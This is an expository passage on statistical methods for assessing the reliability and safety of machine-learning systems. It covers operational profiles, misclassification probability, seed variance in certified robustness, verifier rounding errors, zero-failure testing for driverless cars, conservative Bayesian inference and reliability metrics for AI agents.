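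Neither the mean nor an overall CVaR shows who bears the losses. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the track. It fails to detect one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although people with dark skin are 200 times as likely to go undetected. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) argues that in safety-critical applications, large errors should be rare in the population as a whole, wherever they come from. The train example is a good reason to add a limit for each group.

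### A robot with three outcomes

O'Brien and colleagues report the probabilities of success, task failure and harmful failure separately, which avoids assigning a numerical weight to harm. Success means completing the task without causing harm. A task failure means not completing the task but causing no harm. A harmful failure means causing harm, whether or not the system completes the task. The three probabilities add up to one.

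The test used a simulated robot that moves 5 inches forwards or backwards every second for 100 seconds. It has to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting an obstacle that crosses its path. The scenarios differ in the distance to the goal, the obstacle's speed and the time at which it starts moving. In 100,000 scenarios drawn evenly from the permitted ranges, the neural network controlling the robot succeeded in 90.35%, had a task failure in 4.18% and had a harmful failure in 5.47%.

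All the task failures occurred when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or slower. The network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass and then ran out of time. All the harmful failures occurred with goals at 38.47 inches or more.

The overall harm rate of 5.47% is therefore an average that fits neither near goals nor far ones. For goals of up to 30 inches, the observed harm rate is zero. Goals between 30 and 50 inches make up 40% of the test scenarios and account for all the harm, so their harm rate is 5.47% / 0.40, or about 13.7%. At these rates, a factory that only needs short movements should expect no collisions, while one that only needs long movements should expect a collision in about one of every seven tasks.

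To make such predictions for any mix of scenarios, O'Brien and colleagues divided each of the three ranges into ten equal parts, which gives 1,000 regions with about 100 tests each. Then

harm rate in use ≈ Σ p(region) · (harmful failures in the region / tests in the region)

The same formula gives the rates of success and task failure. They predicted all three rates for four new operating conditions and ran 100,000 simulations of each to check:

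- goals between 0 and 30 inches
- goals between 30 and 50 inches
- goals between 30 and 50 inches, with obstacle speeds following a bell curve around 3 inches per second
- the same obstacle speeds, with goals following a bell curve around 35 inches

Every prediction was within two percentage points of the observed rate. This is good evidence that reweighting works when the profile is known exactly, as it is in a simulator. But an error of two points would make the method useless for a hazard that must occur less than once in a million tasks.

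The predictions were less accurate for the bell curves because the formula assumes that scenarios within a region are distributed as they were in the test, and these weren't. The bell curve for speed extends below zero, and the researchers set all negative speeds to zero. As a result, the obstacle was stationary in more than two fifths of the scenarios in the slowest speed band, whereas the test speeds in that band were spread evenly. Smaller regions would reduce the error but require more tests.

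Separating the outcomes also led O'Brien and colleagues to a repair. They added a safety function that capped the goal distance given to the network at 37.97 inches. The robot could still reach a more distant goal because it keeps moving after it reaches its supposed one. In 100,000 new scenarios, harmful failures fell from 5.47% to 0.007%, or seven collisions. Success rose to 95.19% because the robot now waited for the obstacle in many scenarios where it had previously crashed. Task failures rose slightly, to 4.81%. Training had already penalised a collision by 50 points and rewarded reaching the goal with only 30, but this had not been enough to teach the network when to wait.

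The method requires a list of every variable that affects the outcome and at least one test in every region, and neither is available for a camera on a public road. In a follow-up on pedestrian detection, *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (2021), the predicted share of detected pedestrians was within 2 to 5 points of the observed share for safety-critical pedestrians and within 0.5 to 2.5 points for others. The exception was large groups at night, for which the new data contained only one image. *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (2022) estimates the new profile from unlabelled pictures, which are much cheaper to collect. It reports the share of pictures that fall outside every tested region as the probability of an unknown outcome.

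### The chance that the next input is misclassified

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the operational profile with measurements of robustness. Their score is the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), the chance that the next input, drawn from the operational profile, is misclassified. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

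pmi = Σ (probability that the next input falls in the cell) · (share of inputs in the cell that the network misclassifies)

Their simplest example has points of two colours in a square with sides of length 1. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the cell size. The closest two points of different colours were about 0.004 apart, so the researchers used 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. They assume that every point in such a cell has the same true colour.
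2. Estimate how likely each cell is. They place a small smooth bump on every data point and add the bumps up, a method called kernel density estimation.
3. Estimate the failure rate in each cell. They draw random points from the cell, run the network on them and count the wrong answers.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

If the colours stood for traffic lights, mistaking red for green would be dangerous, while mistaking green for red would mostly waste time. The method can give each type of mistake its own probability.

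The table compares the ordinary test error, the average failure rate when all cells count equally, and the pmi.

| Data | Test error | Average cell failure | pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

On the two image sets, the average cell failure is much higher than the test error. The ordinary test uses each image once, unaltered, but the cell test also uses noisy versions, on which these networks often fail.

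The pmi and the average cell failure differ only in their weights, so they are equal if all cells are equally likely. On MNIST, the estimated profile is very uneven, and the pmi is lower than the average, evidently because the network does better in the likelier cells. For the coloured points, the pmi is higher than the average because the points are most crowded along the boundary between the colours, where most mistakes happen. The estimated profile for CIFAR-10 is nearly flat, so the two figures are almost equal.

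(The paper's upper confidence limit for the coloured points, 0.4899%, is suspiciously close to the estimate of 0.4891%. With the variance it lists, its own formula would give 0.88%. The listed variance may really be a standard deviation.)

### How far to trust the pmi

Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample of the inputs in use, but acknowledge that this is often false, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples for each class. Unlabelled data from real operation can replace the sample. If these data are scarce, an evaluator can work with a range of profiles, which produces a range of scores. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this with the imprecise Dirichlet model. If 5 of 100 logged inputs came at night, and the evaluator gives prior uncertainty the weight of two extra inputs, the share of night inputs lies between 5/102 and 7/102, or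 4.9% and 6.9%.

If the test images were a random sample of the inputs met in use, as assumed, their error rate would already be an unbiased estimate of the pmi. With the usual 10,000 test images, chance would rarely shift that estimate by more than 0.3 percentage points on MNIST or 0.6 on CIFAR-10. But the reported pmi is 1.3 points higher than the test error on MNIST and about 15 points higher on CIFAR-10, so the reported pmi must apply to a different set of inputs.

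The most likely reason is the assumption that all inputs within a cell are equally probable. For an image, this means adding independent random noise to every pixel, and most real perturbations are not like that. Zhao and colleagues expect only noise to matter within such small cells, and say that a safety argument would need to justify this. The pmi could be the better estimate for a camera whose pictures are noisier than the test set, but the ordinary test error is more believable when the pictures resemble the test images.

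Most cells contain no data, so their true labels are unknown. The researchers therefore run the network on random inputs from each cell and take its most common answer as the true label. They justify this by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, which is enough to make the most common answer correct with two classes but not with ten. For example, a network could classify 30% of a cell correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing, and label another 60% of it "8". The researchers would then take "8" as the true label and measure a failure rate of 40% instead of 70%. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, the measured failure rate is zero. The pmi is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar inputs, which are often the ones that worry safety engineers most.

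The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A square needs 62,500 cells, but dividing each of the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image into only ten steps gives 10^784. For images, Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and approximately reconstructs it from them. They estimated the profile with 8 numbers per image for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and measured failure only in the 170,000 most probable cells for MNIST and the 23,000 most probable for CIFAR-10. To be safe, they suggest setting the failure rate of all the other cells to 100%. If the tested cells cover 99% of the profile, this adds only one percentage point to the estimated failure rate, but even that would be far too much for a system that must be highly reliable.

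### Robots under water and on wheels

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method to robots. Instead of testing the most probable cells, they choose images from the data set at random, measure the failure rate in a small region around each one, and calculate a weighted average:

pmi ≈ Σ wᵢ · λᵢ / Σ wᵢ

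Here λᵢ is the failure rate around image i, and wᵢ is its estimated probability under the profile.

This formula appears to count the profile twice. If the data set is a random sample of use, as Dong and colleagues assume, common kinds of image already appear in it more often, and the weights increase their influence again. Suppose two regions are equally large. One contains 90% of inputs and has a failure rate of 1%, and the other contains 10% and has a failure rate of 20%. The true pmi is 2.9%, but the formula gives about 1.2%. A plain average over the randomly chosen images would give the right answer.

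The comparison with a flat profile, which uses no weights, should not have this problem. In most of the experiments, adversarial training lowered both the pmi and the unweighted average. It did so for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simulated underwater robot that has to recognise objects such as pipes, gas canisters and its docking cage. For a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss can cancel out the benefit of greater robustness. Critical epsilons measured only on correctly classified inputs would not reveal this loss.

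### Describing the operating domain

All these methods need a profile, but a new product may have no records to estimate it from. Engineers can instead specify the profile themselves. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) considers a careful description of the input probabilities a key requirement when defining the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work.

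Wiesbrock shows how to do this for automatic trains. Engineers list the things a train can meet, such as signals, vehicles and kinds of weather, together with their properties. They then state how common each property is and how the properties depend on one another, for example that fewer pedestrians are out when it rains. A program calculates the probability of every combination. The dependencies can change these probabilities a great deal. With storms in 5% of hours and lightning in 2%, the two occur together in 0.1% of hours if they are independent, but in 2% if lightning only comes with storms.

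Unlike Cheng and colleagues' scenario coverage, such a model determines how much each test result should count. It can also be used to reweight old results, as O'Brien and colleagues do. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the combinations further until the network is about equally likely to fail on any input within each one. This would remove the problem that the robot predictions had with bell curves, but Wiesbrock admits that doing it systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources.

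A profile can also narrow a verifier's search. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) trains a second network to learn the distribution of the data, and a verifier then searches only the likely inputs. In principle, if the learned distribution is right, a proof for the most likely 99% of inputs limits violations in use to 1%. The demonstration, on images of handwritten zeros, fell well short of this, mainly because difficulties with the verifier forced the researchers to test a small box containing less than 1% of the intended region. Statistical checks also indicated that the intended region contained unrealistic images, which makes a proof harder to obtain but no less valid.

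For language models, even a detailed list of tasks leaves out important variation, because people phrase the same request in different ways. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt's format shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often each task occurs and how often users phrase it in each way. The distribution of phrasings within a task plays the same role as the distribution of inputs within a cell, and assuming that all phrasings are equally likely is as hard to defend as assuming that all inputs in a cell are.

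Zhao also gives an example of a complete claim for a customer-support model, using hypothetical thresholds. A company would accept the model for conversations about billing disputes only if it was 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of those conversations would end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private information. The claim applies only to the stated customers and the tested version of the service, so a company whose customers ask different questions would have to assess the same model again.

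## How much a score varies with training, test data and sample size

The customer-support company in Zhao's example needs a confidence level because it can only test a sample of conversations, and another sample would give a different failure rate. A confidence interval shows how large such differences are likely to be. If a network has a robust accuracy of s on n randomly chosen inputs, the 95% interval is approximately

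s ± 1.96 · √(s(1 − s) / n)

A robust accuracy of 54% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points if the test used 100 inputs, and about 1 point if it used 10,000. Other scores need their own calculations. For example, Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 inputs for comparing robustness margins.

This interval covers only the choice of test inputs and treats the network as fixed, but training is also partly random. A random number generator sets the network's initial weights and shuffles the training examples, so starting the generator from a different number, called the seed, produces a different network.

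### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST with different seeds and everything else the same. They trained another ten to recognise frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. All the networks had the same small four-layer architecture. Each network trained until it reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars photographs, so the networks in each group were almost equally accurate.

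Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's main competition every year from 2021 to 2025, on the first 100 test images of each set, with a limit of five minutes per image at each L∞ perturbation size. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, across the ten networks, of the share of images proved robust. For the last column, they split the images into two halves and correlated the networks' scores on one half with their scores on the other.

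| Images | Perturbation size | Mean certified | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
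| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on the Mars photographs, so accuracy did not reveal these differences.

The differences between the MNIST networks are real, since the networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. But the size of the spread depends partly on which score is used. Between perturbation sizes of 0.006 and 0.008, mean robust accuracy falls by about 30 points for every 0.001. If one network's critical epsilons are typically 0.001 (about 15%) larger than another's, its robust accuracy in this range could easily be 30 points higher. A score based on the critical epsilons would probably have made the networks look more alike.

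Chance could explain much of the variation on the Mars photographs. If ten equally robust networks each succeeded on a different random selection of images, their scores on 100 images would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The observed standard deviation is between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six sizes, and is clearly larger only at 0.0009. Le and Cao conclude from the weaker correlations that a network with a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new data. That may be true, but 50 images are also too few to rank networks that differ by a few points. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.8.

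### Gains smaller than the spread

Le and Cao compared these standard deviations with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval. The highest standard deviation on MNIST, 28.9 points, is significantly larger than all 11 improvements. The highest on the Mars photographs, 11.8 points, is significantly larger than every improvement except the 9.85-point one. But at the other five perturbation sizes for the Mars photographs, the standard deviation is smaller than at least five of the improvements.

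If networks vary this much, comparing one network per method is nearly useless. To measure the difference between two methods to within 5 points with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 11 networks per method if the standard deviation is 6 points, and about 257 if it is 28.9.

The 11 improvements may still be real, though. Those papers trained networks to be robust, whereas Le and Cao used ordinary training, which doesn't control robustness and may let it vary from seed to seed. The smoothed classifiers that set Sun and colleagues' ACR record seem far more stable, since their averages over three seeds were close to the record scores. Le and Cao also call their results preliminary. They tested a single architecture, and ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Some of the spread may also come from the five-minute time limit, because an image not proved robust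 by then may still be robust. Their request that researchers report confidence intervals is reasonable in any case.

### One deployed network

A manufacturer might train ten networks from different seeds and install the one with the most proofs, since a proof about that network is true however the other nine turned out. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test set. They also doubt that a network has learned the structure of its task if changing the seed can make it much more robust.

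Tuning the seed on the test set inflates the score, although the proofs remain valid. If ten networks are equally robust and their results on 100 images vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring one will on average score almost 8 points too high. The manufacturer can avoid this by choosing the network on one set of images and reporting its score on another. On MNIST, where the two halves agree so closely, the chosen network would keep most of its lead over the others.

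Variation between seeds therefore matters more for comparing training methods than for judging a finished network. It matters to the manufacturer again when they retrain the network, because the old proofs don't apply to the new one.

### When the verifier is wrong

Rounding can make a verifier's proof wrong. In single precision, a common number format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the number format and on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers described as sound are sound only for the full-precision model, which has no rounding errors, and not for the network that runs.

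*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* presents a search that finds counterexamples to robustness claims that a complete verifier had supposedly proved. It also shows how someone, such as a dishonest supplier, could build a network that makes an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) measures how often such errors happen in general-purpose software verifiers. With 900 seconds per problem, the tools reached no verdict on most problems, and 3% of all their results were wrong. Some tools had much higher error rates among their definite verdicts. CBMC got nearly a quarter of its 492 definite verdicts wrong, UAutomizer exactly a quarter, and Pinaka more than a third. All these mistakes were false alarms, in which the tool called a safe network unsafe. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake,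 with about 17% wrong "safe" verdicts.

α,β-CROWN is a specialised tool, so these rates don't show how often its proofs are wrong. But Le and Cao report that the organisers of the 2025 verification competition found that the same verification can give different results on different hardware, again because of rounding. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so they matter most where the correct class is barely ahead. A binary search for the critical epsilon ends at just such a point, and it would be prudent to claim slightly less than the verifier proved.

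### Testing without failures

The interval formula does not work for very reliable systems. If all 100 tests succeed, it gives a success rate of 100% with a margin of zero, even though 100 tests cannot rule out rare failures. Zero-failure testing instead calculates how likely a bad system would be to pass every test.

If a system fails on a share p of inputs and the tests are independent, it passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%. In general, for a confidence level c,

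N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

With c = 0.95, the numerator is almost exactly −3. For small p, the denominator is close to −p, so N is about 3/p. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 inputs therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Zhao's company, with its limit of 2.5%, would need 119 conversations without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7/p tests, or roughly 47,000 for a limit of one failure in 10,000 inputs. The result applies to real use only if the tests follow the operational profile, as they must for the pmi.

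Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, apply this formula to software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. Letting a minor buy age-restricted goods breaks the law, while flagging an adult only takes up a shop assistant's time. They therefore collect N under-age faces, set the age threshold just above the highest estimate for any of them, and score the software by the share of adults who pass without a manual check. A failure rate of 5% requires about 60 faces, 0.5% about 600, and 0.2% about 1,500.

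This score can depend heavily on a single face. In a simulation with 600 under-age faces, one badly overestimated age pushed the threshold up to 26.9 years, and 71% of adults passed. With a different sample of 1,500 faces, the threshold was 25.1 years and 77% of adults passed, although a larger sample normally raises the threshold.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make the software look too reliable. With one algorithm and a random sample, the formula still holds, because the chance that more than a share p of minors would exceed the highest of N estimates is also (1 − p)^N. It fails if a supplier tries several algorithms on the same faces and submits the best.

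### How many miles for a driverless car?

In the best-known application of this calculation, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do (*Driving to Safety*, 2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109, and the cars would have to drive 3/p, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

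Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. For this record, the same formula gives an upper limit of 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the rate for human drivers.

The estimates are even longer if they allow for some deaths. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance of showing it, and an 80% chance would take 11 billion miles. Less severe outcomes take far fewer miles to test. The fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months.

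*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for zero failures. The estimate of 8.8 billion miles uses a Gaussian approximation, but it assumes about 96 deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonably accurate.

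### What prior knowledge buys

Kalra and Paddock calculate as if nobody knew anything about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher behind an alternative method calls this unrealistic because "nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions".

A Bayesian assessor can take those precautions into account. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But few people could justify a complete prior, and after a test with no failures the answer can depend heavily on made-up details of the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its safety goal". It then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with this belief would give after the test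 results.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply this to RAND's problem. Their example assumes a safety goal of ε = 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundred times better than the human rate p. The assessor has confidence θ that the car meets the goal. When no deaths occur, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the human rate, where an unsafe car has the best chance of a clean record. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

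θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose θ is 90% and the cars have driven 69 million miles. The probability of no deaths over that distance is 0.99 for a car at the goal and 0.47 for a car just worse than a human driver. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%. The prior belief therefore reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million.

Whether the formula requires fewer miles than RAND's figure depends entirely on θ, the assessor's confidence in the goal before testing. At 10% confidence, it requires 476 million miles, considerably more than RAND's figure. At 50%, it requires 273 million, almost the same as RAND's. At 95%, it requires none, because the assessor is already confident enough.

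The result therefore depends on what justifies the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple backup systems that bring the car to a safe stop without machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They admit that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. Before a car has driven on public roads, 90% confidence that it is a hundred times safer than a human driver is hard to justify.

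The method is much stricter once people have died. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below the human rate, compared with RAND's 5 billion. It requires more because so many deaths are very unlikely in a car that meets the goal.

Conservative Bayesian inference also needs detailed enough records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor whose log shows that it failed, but not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger. The paper shows that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

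### When more clean tests stop helping

These calculations assume that tests are independent, which is doubtful for a car, because consecutive miles usually have the same weather and similar traffic. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if the assessor isn't sure that tests are independent. Their example is the protection system of a nuclear power station, which must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000.

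In the extreme case of perfect positive correlation, every test has the same result as the first. A system that fails on just over one demand in 10,000 then passes the first test with a probability of just under 0.9999. If it passes that test, it passes all the others too, so a million passes are no more informative than one.

Even a small prior probability that test results are positively correlated can undermine confidence in a system. When Salako and Zhao set this probability at 5%, the conservative confidence in the system rose at first, peaked and then fell towards zero as the system passed more tests. It fell because a long perfect record is eventually more likely to come from a bad system with correlated results than from a good system with independent ones. A good system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands has only about a 0.00005 chance of passing a million tests, while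 a bad system with perfectly correlated results has a chance of almost 0.9999.

The effect can be large even if the assessor has very little doubt. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the assessor sees 100,000 clean tests of software whose safety goal is one failure in 100,000. If the tests are certainly independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.000047. Giving positive correlation a probability of just 0.35% raises this limit to 0.1. (The paper calls this a difference of four orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 2,000.)

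A few failures can help, because a failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation. The assessor's confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although this takes many more tests. Confidence also doesn't collapse if the software might contain no faults, because faultless software would explain any number of clean tests, but it still has a ceiling. An assessor who starts out 70% confident that the software is faultless, and gives positive correlation a 5% probability, can never get beyond about 93%. This exception is little help with neural networks, because nobody expects them to be faultless.

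The falling confidence is a worst case over all the priors that fit the assessor's beliefs, so passing more tests without a failure isn't generally a reason for less confidence. But the assessor has to find out why there were no failures. The tests may all have been easy, or the program that checks the answers may be missing failures. Evidence against these explanations is then more useful than another 100,000 tests.

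### Changing the software

Each of these calculations also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers of driverless cars update the software throughout testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues studied 51 months of Waymo reports, which listed 528 occasions when a human driver took over. Models that extrapolate from such data predicted that a car would typically drive 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next takeover. These forecasts are useful for planning tests, but they can't support a safety claim about the newest version, because an update could have made the car far more dangerous and the models would not reflect this until the next failure.

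*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that it is probably infeasible to use data from earlier versions of machine-learning software to support a reliability claim about a new one, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed inside. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), however, extends conservative Bayesian inference to new versions and environments, if the assessor knows something about how the failure rates before and after the change are related.

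Evidence from an old context has some value in a new one, though not much, when an assessor is fairly confident that the new context is no more dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven through a winter without failure and is now being assessed for summer driving in the same city. The claim under assessment is that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 1,000. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

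In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Combined with 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they raise the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and each further winter scenario adds less. The car and its software stay the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. It would be harder to justify 90% confidence that a retrained network is no worse than the old one, because a new seed alone could change certified robustness on MNIST by tens of points.

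## Combining several attributes into one reliability score

Most of the scores so far measure a single attribute, but a buyer may want one figure that covers several. Cheng and colleagues did not combine their eight metrics. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for AI agents and combines most of them into one score. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a customer database, to carry out a task in many steps.

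Developers usually rate agents by accuracy, the share of tasks they complete. But two file-management agents can both have 80% accuracy even if one fails by putting documents in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting them. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess their systems, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means behaving the same way on every run of the same task. Robustness means coping with changed conditions, predictability means recognising when failure is likely, and safety means that failures do little harm.

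They call the combination "reliability". They argue that the classical definition, failure-free operation over a stated period under stated conditions, doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody can list the demands an agent will meet and it is unclear whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. Their term covers roughly what Avižienis and colleagues call dependability, minus availability and maintainability, which depend mostly on the servers. It also leaves out deliberate attacks, so the score doesn't include attack success rates.

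### The twelve metrics

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | how stable the cost and time of a task are |
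| Robustness | Faults | how much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | how much accuracy remains when data formats change |
| Robustness | Prompts | how much accuracy remains when users reword their requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
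| Predictability | Brier score | how close each stated confidence is to the result |
| Safety | Compliance | the share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | how mild the violations are |

The two action metrics can differ widely. Suppose an agent searches the web, opens a file and then calculates in one run, but opens the file, searches and then calculates in another. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the action mix metric is 1. Two of the three actions must be replaced to turn one sequence into the other, so the action order metric is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

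Each robustness metric is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 64% scores 0.8, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 10% to 8%.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100% after each task. If c is this confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

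An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.

### Two agents that succeed half the time

Suppose a steady agent always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, while an erratic agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on each task. Both have 50% accuracy. A company could use the steady agent for the tasks it can do and give the rest to people, but it could not do this with the erratic one.

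If p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task,

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

For the steady agent, p̂ is always 1 or 0, so its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic agent's true success probability is 0.5 on every task, so its true consistency is 0. In a test with five runs per task, however, p̂ can't be exactly 0.5, and by chance all five runs sometimes agree. The erratic agent's expected score is therefore 0.2. In general, if the true consistency is C, a test with K runs per task gives on average

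C + (1 − C) / K

Rabanser and colleagues do not correct for this. On the project's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, they explain that they want to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate a hypothetical population. That is legitimate, but a buyer cares about future runs. Calculating (K × score − 1) / (K − 1) removes the bias and turns a score of 0.70 from five runs into 0.63. The correction doesn't change the order of agents on this metric if all of them have five runs. It matters when comparing tests with different numbers of runs, because the erratic agent's uncorrected score would average 0.5 with two runs per task and 0.05 with twenty.

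The preprint contained a worse error, which four readers reported. Its formula gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs agreed, so a task with four successes out of five scored no better than a coin toss. The corrected formula gives that task 0.36.

Agents that fail reliably also score well on outcome consistency. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeded 12.9% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.84. No agent scored higher, and three with accuracies between 68% and 79% scored the same. This is partly because outcome consistency can't be lower than (2 × 0.129 − 1)², or 0.55, at an accuracy of 12.9%, whereas it can be zero at 50%.

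To count only reliable success, researchers can use pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one does. The steady agent, which always solves the same half of its tasks, scores 50% on both at any k. The erratic agent, which has an independent 50% chance of success on each run, scores 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5. A programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best would prefer the erratic agent, while an airline whose customers each get one attempt would probably prefer the steady one. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting success on all of k attempts.

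### From twelve metrics to one score

Rabanser and colleagues first calculate a score for each dimension and then average three of them:

consistency = (outcome + average of the two action metrics + resources) / 3

robustness = (faults + environment + prompts) / 3

predictability = Brier score

overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Only eight of the twelve metrics enter the overall score directly. The Brier score makes up a third of it, each of the two action metrics makes up an eighteenth, and each of the other five makes up a ninth. A rise of 0.01 in the Brier score therefore cancels out a fall of 0.03 in outcome consistency.

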